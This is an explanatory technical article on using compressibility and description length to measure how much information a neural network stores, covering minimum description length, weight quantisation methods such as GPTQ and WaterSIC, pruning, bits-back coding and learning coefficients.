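# Compressibility as a measure of what neural networks store

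## What it means to measure stored information by compression

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and whatever the network retains of those examples is stored in the weights. The amount of retained information is hard to measure in bits, because multiplying the number of weights by the bits each one takes up gives only the file size, and a large file can hold very little information. Researchers therefore look for the shortest description of the network that preserves its performance, and use the length of that description as the measure. An object's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it under an agreed code. The shorter this description is relative to the network's file, the more compressible the network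 is.

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin defined an object's complexity as the length of its shortest description. In a 1978 paper, Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a statistical method and coined the name "minimum description length" (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the method to the weights of neural networks in 1993.

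### Bits, probabilities and loss

A code gives each possible message its own string of zeros and ones, called a codeword. If messages are to follow one another without separators, no codeword may be the beginning of another. For three messages a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 work. Giving a the codeword 0 uses up half of all possible strings, because no other codeword can then start with 0. The codewords for b and c use up a quarter each. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^−L, and the shares cannot add up to more than one.

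Probabilities obey the same constraint, so any probability distribution can serve as a code and any code as a distribution. An outcome with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, apart from rounding. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* calls this correspondence its most important observation. If M values are equally likely, each takes log₂ M bits, which is 2 bits for four values and 6.8 bits for 113.

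Grünwald illustrates how a well-chosen code shortens data with a 10,000-digit binary sequence that has about four times as many zeros as ones. A code matched to these frequencies uses 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 bits for each 0, an average of 0.72 bits per digit, so the sequence shrinks to about 7,200 bits. That average is the entropy of the source, and no code does better on average. A code designed for fair coin tosses would use a full bit per digit. The difference of 0.28 bits per digit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code built for another.

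This applies to neural networks because most of them output probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the usual training loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over the words that came next. The loss is therefore a code length, the average number of bits per word needed to encode the text using the model's probabilities. Software usually reports it in natural-log units, each equal to 1.44 bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected loss into the entropy of the source and the KL divergence between source and model. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, because the entropy is a property of the data.

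### The shortest description

The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence, because any fixed code can shorten at most a fraction 2^−k of all strings by more than k bits. For k = 20, that fraction is less than one in a million. Switching to another language changes K(x) by no more than a constant that does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than K(x) itself.

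No program can find the shortest description of every string, so K is uncomputable, and in practice people work with upper bounds. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original, so their combined size cannot be less than K. Lower bounds are nearly impossible to prove for an individual object. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall Chaitin's theorem that each formal system has a constant, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that no one can prove within the system that a particular string's complexity exceeds it, although the complexity of nearly all strings does. So failing to compress a network does not prove that the network is full, because there may be a shorter description that nobody has found.

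The sender and receiver must fix the code before the data are known. Otherwise, someone could design a code in which the codeword "1" stands for exactly those data, and any dataset would appear to compress to a single bit.

Everything so far concerns lossless compression, which gives back the original exactly. It doesn't suit networks, because training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order, and much of that randomness stays in the weights, where no lossless code can compress it. DeMoss and colleagues ran the ordinary compression program bzip2 on the raw weights of small networks throughout training. The file size barely changed, even while the networks' behaviour on unseen examples changed completely. A lossy code saves bits by giving back only something close to the original, as the image format JPEG does when it drops detail too fine for the eye. Whoever uses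 a lossy code has to choose what counts as close. DeMoss and colleagues used only the change in loss and ignored the distance between the old weights and the new ones, because a weight can change a lot without affecting what the network does.

With these pieces one can write down the two-part code, a message that first specifies a model H and then the data D encoded with that model:

L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

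The minimum description length principle (MDL) says to prefer the model that minimises the sum of L(H), the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|H), the number needed to describe the data using the model. A more detailed model is therefore better if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model's description. Grünwald argues that only one code is reasonable for L(D|H), the one built from the model's own probabilities. L(H) has no such natural code, so the same model can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. Most of the difficulties in measuring what a network stores come from L(H).

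### A worked example: addition modulo 113

Take the table of all sums x + y modulo 113, that is, the remainder after dividing x + y by 113. It has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, each with one of 113 values. At 6.8 bits an entry the table comes to about 87,000 bits. The following program prints the same table:

```
for x in range(113):
 for y in range(113):print((x+y)%113)
```

It has 58 characters, or 464 bits at eight bits a character. The two-part code lengths of the table are then as follows.

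| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the table given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: all 113 answers equally likely | almost 0 | 87,000 | 87,000 |
| Lookup table | 87,000 | 0 | 87,000 |
| The rule | 464 | 0 | 464 |

The lookup table predicts every entry perfectly and saves nothing, because all the bits have moved from the data to the model.

A network could store either the answers or the rule. DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on 20% of the entries in this table. Storing those 2,554 answers one by one takes about 17,400 bits, still far more than the rule. Yet a network that has stored the answers and one that has found the rule can both reach a training loss near zero, so the loss does not distinguish them. Their file sizes would also be identical. A single transformer layer of the width they used has 196,608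 weights in its matrices in the standard layout. At 32 bits each, these weights take 6.3 million bits, about seventy times as many as the entire table, whichever solution the network has learned. The two networks differ in L(H), and detecting that difference requires a good code for H.

Real data mix rules with exceptions. Suppose somebody corrupts 1% of the table at random, or 128 entries. A model that gives the rule's answer a probability of 99% and spreads the rest over the other 112 values encodes the corrupted table in about 1,900 bits, on top of the bits for the rule. Another model might memorise the exceptions, but storing them also takes about 1,900 bits. The totals are about equal, but the model that memorises the exceptions holds about 1,900 more bits, and its loss is zero instead of 0.15 bits per entry.

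### Weights, function and data

Someone who claims to have compressed a network may have compressed the list of weight values, the function the weights compute, or the training data given the model. The compressed sizes of these three can differ by large amounts.

The weight values are the most concrete of the three. One can treat them as a string and look for the shortest program that prints it. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) does this explicitly, describing the weights independently of any dataset.

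Many different lists of weights compute the same function, though. The transformers above have an inner layer of 512 units, and rearranging those units with their connections changes the file but not the outputs. There are 512! arrangements (the product of all whole numbers up to 512), so a literal copy of the weights uses about 3,900 bits to record which one training happened to produce. That is more than eight times the length of the program for the whole table. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) deals with this by defining a function's description length as the length of the shortest codeword for any hypothesis (here, a parameter setting) that yields it. The length of any code for a particular set of weights is then an upper bound on the function's description length, possibly a loose one.

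In the two-part code, L(D|H) is the length of the training data encoded using the model, which is the loss summed over all examples. When people say that a language model is a good compressor of text, they usually mean only that this length is short. By that measure, any model with a low loss is a good compressor, whatever its size, and so is the lookup table.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that theories of compression in a network's weights and theories of compression in its internal representations of inputs developed separately, and that it is largely unclear whether both concern the same property. To measure what a network has stored, it is natural to consider the function it computes, because the network did not learn the order of its hidden units or the noise left over from its random start. Nobody can search all the weight settings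 that compute a given function, so in practice researchers compress the particular weights they have and allow some error.

### How much compression a network withstands

This leads to the definition in common use, which takes a compression scheme of adjustable strength and a loss tolerance ε, and measures compressibility as the strength at which the network's loss has risen from its original value L to L + ε. Urdshals and colleagues measure compressibility this way, on the intuition that a network that encodes its solution in a small part of its capacity can be compressed heavily before its loss rises much, while one that uses all its capacity cannot.

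Their main scheme is quantisation, storing each weight as one of a small set of values. Allowing n values takes about log₂ n bits per weight, and the measurement uses the smallest n that keeps the loss increase within ε. They measured Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A major advantage of this definition is that anyone with the weights and some data can apply it. However, the result depends on the scheme, on ε, and on what sender and receiver already share.

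The choice of compression scheme affects the estimate because each scheme finds only certain kinds of redundancy. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, their estimates were about twice as large as when they also replaced the weight matrices with simpler ones. In some of their networks, the estimates from rounding alone also missed the fall in complexity that accompanies the move from memorising to generalising. Some schemes give no usable estimate. When Urdshals and colleagues deleted attention heads (components of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text), the loss rose so unevenly that they did not read off a threshold. If two schemes give complete descriptions at the same ε, the shorter one is the better estimate because both are upper bounds.

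A larger tolerance ε always permits a shorter description. One can use MDL to choose ε. A tolerance of 0.01 bits per example over a million examples adds 10,000 bits to the encoded data, so it shortens the total code if the model shrinks by more than that. DeMoss and colleagues stress that a damaged network can therefore be part of a shorter lossless code for the data than the intact one. Urdshals and colleagues instead set ε at 0.5 because their quantisation curves bend sharply upwards at about that point, and they found the same qualitative picture at other values. Comparisons between networks therefore seem more reliable than the absolute number of bits, but they can still depend on the threshold. With factorisation, which splits each weight matrix into smaller ones, the curve for the largest Pythia model late in training bent at a loss increase between 1 and 1.5, so the common threshold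 fell at a different stage of that model's decline. The result also depends on the data used to measure the loss. If that data is general web text, compression preserves what helps with web text but may remove a rarer skill without noticeably raising the loss.

What the sender and receiver already share is the least obvious of the three, and it can change the answer most. The sender only needs to transmit what the receiver doesn't have, and nearly every scheme assumes the receiver knows the architecture. If the receiver also has the random seed, a short number from which the software generated all the initial weights, it needs no further bits to reconstruct those weights. Without the seed, the initial weights look like noise, and if the generator is strong, no practical method will compress them. A receiver that has the architecture, the seed, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the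 weights) and the training data in their original order can repeat the run and obtain the final weights without being sent any bits, provided the hardware computes identically. Some protocols fall between these extremes. In prequential coding, for example, which Yang and colleagues describe, the receiver knows the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and the inputs, and the sender transmits only the correct answers.

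Taken to its limit, this reasoning seems to imply that some highly capable networks store almost no information. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned only from the rules and its own play. The rules and learning algorithm are both short to write down, so the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights is small, yet the networks are large and play better than any human. Finzi and colleagues think a measure that says AlphaZero learned almost nothing is inadequate, and they attribute the problem to the assumption of unlimited computing power. They instead use a two-part code that allows only programs that finish within a set time. They call the length of the model part under that restriction "epiplexity", and it varies with the time allowed. For a receiver without enough computing power to rerun AlphaZero's training, the short description is useless and the weights carry a great deal of information.

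## Compressing the weights directly, and how far that can go

The most direct way to shorten a network's description is to encode its list of weights in fewer bits. Engineers have put a lot of work into this because smaller files make large models cheaper to run. Each method also gives an upper bound on how much a network stores.

### Lossless coding

Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and seven give the mantissa, the digits after the binary point, so a weight equals ±1.mantissa × 2^exponent. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but most weights are similar in size, so they use only a few. If the weights follow a Gaussian (bell curve) with standard deviation 1, about 27% lie between 1 and 2 in absolute value, 30% between 0.5 and 1, 19% between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. Six exponents cover 95% of the weights, and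 the entropy of the exponent is about 2.5 bits. Positive and negative signs are equally likely and the mantissa digits are nearly random, so neither the sign nor the mantissa compresses much. Each weight therefore needs about 1 + 2.5 + 7 = 10.5 bits on average instead of 16.

Measurements on real models agree. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) puts the exponent at 2 to 3 bits, the mantissa at 6 to 7 and the whole weight at roughly 10 to 12. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) gives about 10.5 bits per weight for Meta's Llama-3 models. A lossless compressor that codes each weight separately can therefore remove about a third of the file.

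The calculation assumed only that the weights follow a bell curve, so an untrained network with random Gaussian weights would shrink by the same third. The saving therefore doesn't measure what training has put into the weights. This fits the bzip2 experiment by DeMoss and colleagues, where file sizes barely changed during training. Most of the 10.5 bits are low-order digits, and any large further saving requires discarding some of them.

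### Rounding to a grid

The simplest lossy method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ and transmits the multiple as an integer. If every integer gets the same number of bits, the step must be large enough for the available integers to reach the largest weight, and 4 bits allow only 16 levels. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes the problem this causes in current hardware formats, where a group of weights shares one scale set by its largest member. If a group's typical weight is 0.02 and its largest is 0.2, seven levels on each side of zero give a step of about 0.029, so the closest levels to the typical weight are 0 and 0.029.

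Smaller groups limit the damage, but the scales are part of the description too. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight. The NVFP4 format, which stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, adds 0.5 bits.

Entropy coding avoids the problem by giving short codewords to the common integers near zero and long ones to the rare large integers. An outlier then takes a few extra bits to store but doesn't change the grid for the other weights.

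### The limit for Gaussian weights

How much better could a cleverer scheme do? Information theory answers this with the rate–distortion function R(D), the fewest bits per value with which one can store a source at an average squared error of at most D. For independent Gaussian values with variance σ²,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), for D ≤ σ².

A counting argument explains the formula. A list of n weights is a point in n-dimensional space, and for large n it almost always lies in a ball of radius about σ√n around the origin. One codeword can stand for every point in a smaller ball of radius √(nD) around it. Covering the large ball takes at least (σ/√D)ⁿ small ones, the ratio of their volumes. Taking the logarithm of this number and dividing by n gives R(D). Each additional bit per weight therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter.

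Rounding comes close to this limit. With a fine step Δ the average squared error is Δ²/12, and the entropy of the resulting integers is about ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − log₂ Δ. Combining the two gives

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D) + ½ log₂(2πe/12),

and the last term is 0.255 bits. For σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, rounding needs 3.05 bits per weight and the limit is 2.79. The loss arises because a grid divides space into cubes, while balls would keep the error smaller for the same volume.

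Real weights are only roughly Gaussian. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) shows that their distribution has heavier tails. For a given variance, a Gaussian source is the hardest to compress under squared error, so a code that used the weights' true distribution, or the dependences between them, could need fewer bits than the formula gives. The Gaussian limit is therefore a benchmark for compression algorithms, but it isn't a proven minimum for any particular network.

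### Rounding by the effect on outputs

A layer multiplies its weight matrix W by a vector of inputs x, and the rest of the network receives only the product Wx. An error in a weight that multiplies a large input therefore does more harm than the same error elsewhere, but the formula so far treats all weight errors as equally harmful. GPTQ, a widely used method that Frantar and colleagues published in 2023, accounts for this difference by choosing rounded weights Ŵ that keep the average of ‖Wx − Ŵx‖² small. Besides W, it needs only the matrix Σ, which holds the average product of each pair of inputs and is estimated by running sample text through the network.

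Finding the best rounded matrix is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large layers. GPTQ rounds the matrix one column at a time. After rounding each column, it works out how the layer's outputs have changed and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the change as possible.

Suppose two inputs always have the same value x, both of their weights are 0.4, and weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number makes both 0, so the output falls from 0.8x to 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and then rounds it to 1. This moves the weights further from their original values than plain rounding does, but it reduces the squared output error from 0.64x² to 0.04x².

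In *QAM-W*, Sharma and Dobek (2026) measured the relative error in the weights and in the layer outputs of Mistral 7B, an open language model, at about 4.1 bits per weight. GPTQ left an error of 13.5% in the weights but only 7.0% in the outputs. Another method, AWQ, which rescales important input channels before rounding, left 33.2% in the weights and 34.0% in the outputs. The KL divergence between the compressed model's predictions and the original's was 0.020 for GPTQ and 0.031 for AWQ.

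The choice of method can also distort comparisons between networks. Sharma and Dobek rounded only the feed-forward layers to 4 bits. Plain rounding raised perplexity by 1.9% on Mistral 7B and by 24.6% on Qwen2.5-3B. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word.) With GPTQ, a better rounding procedure, the increases were 0.9% and 2.9%. Plain rounding therefore makes the Qwen model look far less compressible than the Mistral model, although most of the difference disappears with GPTQ.

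### Unequal inputs and WaterSIC

If we measure errors by their effect on outputs, giving every weight the same number of bits is no longer optimal. For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 16 and 1, their weights have variance 1, and we can use an average of 3 bits per weight. An equal split gives weighted errors of 16/64 and 1/64, with a mean of 0.133. Using 4 bits for the first weight and 2 for the second makes both errors 1/16, which lowers the mean to 0.0625. The equal split would need another 0.54 bits per weight to match that.

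The general rule has the name reverse waterfilling. Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs along the i-th of their principal directions, the uncorrelated directions into which one can decompose the inputs. For some water level τ, each direction gets

½ log₂(λᵢ/τ) bits if λᵢ > τ, and no bits otherwise.

When the budget is large enough for every direction to receive bits, the lowest achievable error is σ² · 2^(−2R) times the geometric mean of the λᵢ. For a code that ignores the differences between directions, the arithmetic mean replaces the geometric mean, so the error is always at least as large.

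But the receiver also needs the principal directions, which for a layer with n inputs form an n × n matrix, about as large as the weight matrix itself. Lifar and colleagues avoid sending this matrix with WaterSIC, an algorithm that keeps the original input coordinates and GPTQ's column-by-column procedure but gives each column its own step size. The step is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the part of the column's input that the preceding inputs cannot predict linearly, so a column gets a coarser grid when the preceding inputs almost determine its own. The receiver needs only one additional number per column, which adds about 0.004 bits per weight with 16-bit numbers and 4,096 rows.

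The product of these variances equals the determinant of Σ, which is also the product of the λᵢ. WaterSIC therefore reaches the ideal geometric mean for any inputs, and its only loss is the 0.255 bits from cubic cells. GPTQ uses the same step for every column, which adds a further loss of half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the variances. That ratio has no upper bound, so GPTQ can be arbitrarily far from the limit.

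On actual models, GPTQ with entropy coding may perform almost as well as WaterSIC. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, calculated the difference from the input statistics of Llama-3-8B and found that GPTQ with entropy coding comes within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC if the inputs are first randomly rotated.

Both results assume independent Gaussian weights, many rows and fine steps. But the most interesting compression uses coarse steps, at 1 to 3 bits per weight, where the evidence is experimental. Lifar and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-1B and measured its perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The table shows their perplexities converted to the increase in loss over the uncompressed model, in bits per token.

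| Bits per weight (approximate) | GPTQ with entropy coding | WaterSIC | WaterSIC with fine-tuned scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.15 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 1 | not reported | 3.08 | 1.64 |

WaterSIC at 3 bits does slightly better than GPTQ at 4. This saving of a full bit is much more than the 0.1 bit that Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculated for another Llama model, and the unequal step sizes probably don't account for all of it. The comparison ran GPTQ without random rotation, and the practical version of WaterSIC has other refinements, such as correcting for errors introduced by earlier layers.

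The results for Qwen3-8B, whose original perplexity is 9.73, follow the same pattern. At 4.125 bits, the method matters little: plain rounding gives 10.30, GPTQ 10.10 and WaterSIC 9.79. At 2.125 bits, plain rounding gives 2 × 10¹⁰, GPTQ 57.5 and WaterSIC 11.4.

When compressibility is used to measure stored information, its definition usually applies at low bit rates. With a loss tolerance of 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), the same network, Llama-3.2-1B, compresses to about 2 bits per weight under WaterSIC, somewhat less with fine-tuned scales, and between 2.5 and 3 under entropy-coded GPTQ. Models in everyday use are even further from the compression limit because, as Jokar explains, the standard 4-bit formats use the same number of bits for every weight. These formats avoid entropy codes partly because decoding is slow. According to Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, unpacking entropy-coded values on a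 graphics processor takes about ten times as long as loading uncompressed ones.

### Factorisation and pruning

One can also store fewer numbers instead of storing each weight less precisely. Low-rank factorisation replaces an m × n matrix with the product of an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix, which together hold k(m + n) numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this saves space only if k is below 2,048. The standard way to find the factors is the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of terms, each a column times a row, scaled by a number called its singular value. Keeping the k terms with the largest singular values gives the smallest possible squared error in the weights for that k.

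The saving depends on how unevenly the strengths are distributed. In a large square matrix of independent Gaussian values, the strongest quarter of the patterns holds only 62% of the total squared weight. Keeping that quarter halves the number of values but loses the other 38%. Going from 8 bits per weight to 4 also halves the storage, but leaves an error of about 0.6%, even with simple rounding and an entropy code. Factorisation is therefore a poor way to compress anything that resembles noise, and works well only where training has concentrated a matrix in a few directions.

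As with rounding, one can weight the error by its effect on outputs. ASVD scales each input channel by its typical activity before the decomposition and reverses the scaling afterwards, while SVD-LLM refits the factors to minimise the output error on sample text. Xu applied these methods and plain decomposition to Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and tried to predict the damage from the weights alone. The main predictor was the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared) multiplied by the fraction of parameters kept. For ASVD, this product predicted the loss of accuracy on test questions well, with correlations of 0.89 in attention layers and 0.84 in feed-forward layers. Perplexity was much harder to predict, and the best formula reached a correlation of only 0.09 across all layers together, so the singular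 values of the weights do not yet give a quick way to estimate compressibility as measured by loss.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, while Wanda removes those with the lowest product of weight size and input activity. The compressed model also has to record which weights are left, and reports of pruned fractions often omit the space this takes. If half of the weights remain at random positions, recording the positions takes one bit per original weight. A 16-bit model pruned by half therefore needs 9 bits per original weight instead of 8, and a 4-bit model needs 3 instead of 2. Removing entire rows or columns avoids nearly all of this overhead but gives less freedom in choosing what to remove.

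Pruning and low-rank factorisation are both closely related to the optimal allocation of bits. Pruning sets weights to zero, which is already a value on the rounding grid, and an entropy code gives zero a very short codeword when it is common. Reverse waterfilling gives no bits to directions below the water level, which has the same effect as a low-rank factorisation, or as pruning whole columns if those directions coincide with single inputs. WaterSIC does some of this explicitly by deleting every input whose variance is below a thousandth of the layer's median. Pruning and factorisation are therefore mainly useful for shortening a description when they capture structure that rounding each weight separately would miss, as factorisation did in the small networks of DeMoss and colleagues.

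### How fast the error falls per bit

The theory also predicts how quickly a compressed model approaches the original as bits are added. The KL divergence between their predictions is zero when the two agree and grows with the square of small differences. Since each additional bit per weight divides the squared error by four, it should also divide the KL divergence by about four, or 0.60 orders of magnitude.

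Sharma and Dobek compared this prediction with measurements on three models. The KL divergence was about 0.1 at 4.0 bits, 0.003 at 5.5 bits and 0.001 at 8.1 bits, which they summarise as a fall of 0.50 orders of magnitude per bit. They attribute the shortfall to the bit rates being too low for the formula to hold exactly. However, the three points come from three different compression methods, and the rate of decline is far from constant. The divergence falls by a factor of about ten per bit between 4.0 and 5.5 bits, but only about 1.5 per bit between 5.5 and 8.1 bits.

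Their tables allow a cleaner test because they include the paper's own method, with the same scaling, at both 3.5 and 5.5 bits. Between those rates, the divergence fell from 0.037 to 0.003 on TinyLlama, from 0.067 to 0.006 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.019 to 0.002 on Mistral 7B. It therefore fell by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5 per bit, which is reasonably close to the predicted four given how coarsely the smaller values are rounded. The Gaussian theory describes the trade-off fairly well in this range, even though its assumptions hold only approximately. It cannot hold at the lowest rates, where the error is no longer small. In the WaterSIC results for Llama-3.2-1B, each bit removed between 4 and 2 bits multiplies the increase in loss by five to six.

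### Training on more data

Kumar and colleagues also found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2025) that quantising a model's weights after training does more damage if the model was trained on more data per parameter. This would make sense if the extra data put more information into the same number of weights, leaving fewer digits that can be rounded away without harm.

The finding supports that explanation but does not establish it. Longer training might also produce more outliers, or make the loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights for other reasons. Quantisation would then do more damage even if the model stored no more information. A quantiser that handles outliers well could help to separate these possibilities. If outliers were responsible, it should shrink the difference between briefly and heavily trained models, as happened with the difference between Qwen and Mistral.

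The quantiser also affects whether a fixed number of bits is better used for many coarse weights or fewer precise ones. Lifar and colleagues note that one study put the best precision below 2 bits per parameter and another slightly above 3. They argue that robust estimates require a quantiser known to be near the limit.

### Why a limit on the weights is not a limit on the function

Even a perfect quantiser would only give the shortest description of the weights it received, but the same function can be described using any other weights that compute it. Exact symmetries account for little of this freedom in a large model. Each feed-forward layer of Mistral 7B has 14,336 hidden units, and specifying their order takes about 177,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit for each of the layer's 176 million weights. Jokar describes another symmetry, in which inserting a matrix and its inverse between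 two layers changes the weights without changing the output. A rotation of the 4,096-dimensional signal between layers has 8.4 million free values, about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

There is much more room for compression if the weights can compute different values inside the network, as long as they predict the text equally well. Lifar and colleagues held the rounded integers of Qwen3-8B fixed at 4.125 bits per weight and trained only the row and column scales. The perplexity fell to 9.67, slightly below the original model's 9.73. The compressed network predicted the test text better than the original, even though any departure from the original layer outputs would count as error if compression were judged by closeness to them.

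Compressing a network's weights directly can take far more bits than describing how to reproduce them. In an extreme case, a network with a billion weights is initialized from a known 64-bit seed and trained briefly on ten texts of 1,000 characters each. A 10-kilobyte training program, the seed and the texts together take about 160,000 bits, and a receiver who runs the program gets the exact weights. Storing the weights at 4 bits each takes four billion bits, 25,000 times as many.

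No ordinary weight compressor would find the short description, because the weights still look like the Gaussian noise they started from. Weighting errors by their effect on outputs helps only a little. Ten such texts contain perhaps 2,500 tokens, so the inputs to a layer of width 4,096 span at most 2,500 directions. The other directions need no bits, but that still leaves more than two billion bits.

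This is consistent with the rate–distortion theorem, which concerns the average over all lists of weights a truly random source could produce. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ starting networks, and with the program and texts fixed, each leads to a single trained network, so the seed is enough to identify it. The description is short only because the texts are short. For a model trained on trillions of words, the training text would take far more bits than the weights unless the receiver already had it.

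## From the volume of good parameters to a code length

When more weight settings predict the data about equally well, a sender needs fewer bits to specify one of them. This idea dates from the early 1990s. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions, makes the relationship precise for very large datasets.

### Noisy weights and bits-back coding

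In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp objected to codes that round every weight to the same precision, since a network often works just as well when some of its weights are very imprecise. They replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q and let training adjust both its mean and its spread. A wide Q takes few bits to describe, but it adds noise to the weight, which makes the network's predictions worse, so the data take more bits. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and the data.

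With bits-back coding, a noisy weight need not take more bits to send than a precise one, even though the sender has to describe both a mean and a spread. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing the method in 1990, before Hinton and van Camp.

Sender and receiver first agree on a distribution P for the weight, say a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose training ends with a distribution Q that has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value from Q, then transmits this value with the code built from P. If the possible values are 2⁻²⁰ apart, transmitting the value takes 21.5 bits on average. The sender then transmits the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right answers.

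The receiver, who already has the inputs, now has the right answers too. By running the same training algorithm, the receiver arrives at the same Q and can work out which random bits the sender used to draw the value, 18.7 bits on average. If the sender used part of some other message instead of random bits, the receiver has received that part for free. The net cost of the weight is therefore 21.5 − 18.7 = 2.8 bits. In general it is

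KL(Q‖P) = average over Q of log(Q(w)/P(w)),

and the spacing of the values cancels out. If the standard deviation of Q were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the weight would cost only 0.6 bits, and a weight with Q = P costs nothing. The refund is only worth something if the sender has another message to send and the receiver can repeat the training exactly. Someone who just wants a smaller file gains nothing from it.

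Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training examples. They measured error on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Limiting the information in the weights reduced the error on unseen molecules from 0.967 to 0.286, slightly lower than the 0.317 they got with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights.

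However, the solution with the shortest total description was useless. All its weights were equal except for one bias, and its error was about 1. Training found the better network only because Hinton and van Camp phased in the penalty on the weights' description length, and they called the result a serious embarrassment for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. One known weakness of their code is that it treats the noise in each weight as independent. If the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount does not change the loss. Independent noise cannot be limited to these offsetting changes, so the code uses bits to specify both weights precisely when only their sum matters.

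### Counting the good settings

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber considered the whole region of good weights. They looked for a flat minimum, which they defined as "a large connected region in weight space where the error remains approximately constant" (quoted in Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*). The volume of such a region includes good settings in every direction, including directions that change several weights at once.

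A simple code shows how to convert volume into bits. Suppose the sender and receiver share a long list of random parameter settings, drawn uniformly from the allowed space. The sender finds the first setting whose loss is within ε of the minimum and transmits its position in the list. If good settings fill a fraction f of the space, the position is 1/f on average and can be encoded in an average of about log₂(1/f) + 1.4 bits. Finding a good setting this way would take far too many draws for a real network, but the code is still valid.

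Three example losses show how much f can vary. Each depends on two weights between −1 and 1, so the possible settings form a square of area 4. Each loss has a minimum of zero, and ε is 10⁻⁴.

- For w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of radius 0.01. Its area is π/10,000, or 0.00785% of the square, which gives 13.6 bits.
- For w₁², they form a strip 0.02 wide across the whole square, because w₂ can take any value. This is 1% of the square, or 6.6 bits.
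- For w₁²w₂², the condition is |w₁w₂| ≤ 0.01, and the good settings form a cross along both axes. If |w₁| is below 0.01, every w₂ works. Otherwise the allowed share of w₂ is 0.01/|w₁|. Adding these up gives 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or 5.6% of the square, which takes 4.2 bits.

The differences grow as the tolerance shrinks.

| Loss | Good share of the square | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Bits at 10⁻⁶ | Bits at 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
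|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | (π/4)ε | 13.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | ε^½ | 6.6 | 10.0 | 13.3 | ½ | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | ε^½ (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 4.2 | 7.0 | 9.9 | ½ | 2 |

All three shares follow the same general law. If the loss is an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series around every point), the volume of settings within ε of the minimum is, for small ε,

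V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Sumio Watanabe brought this law into statistics from algebraic geometry. When V includes only the settings near a particular solution w*, and ε is the increase over the loss at w*, the exponent is called the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*. If λ is smaller, the good region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls, so the sender needs fewer additional bits.

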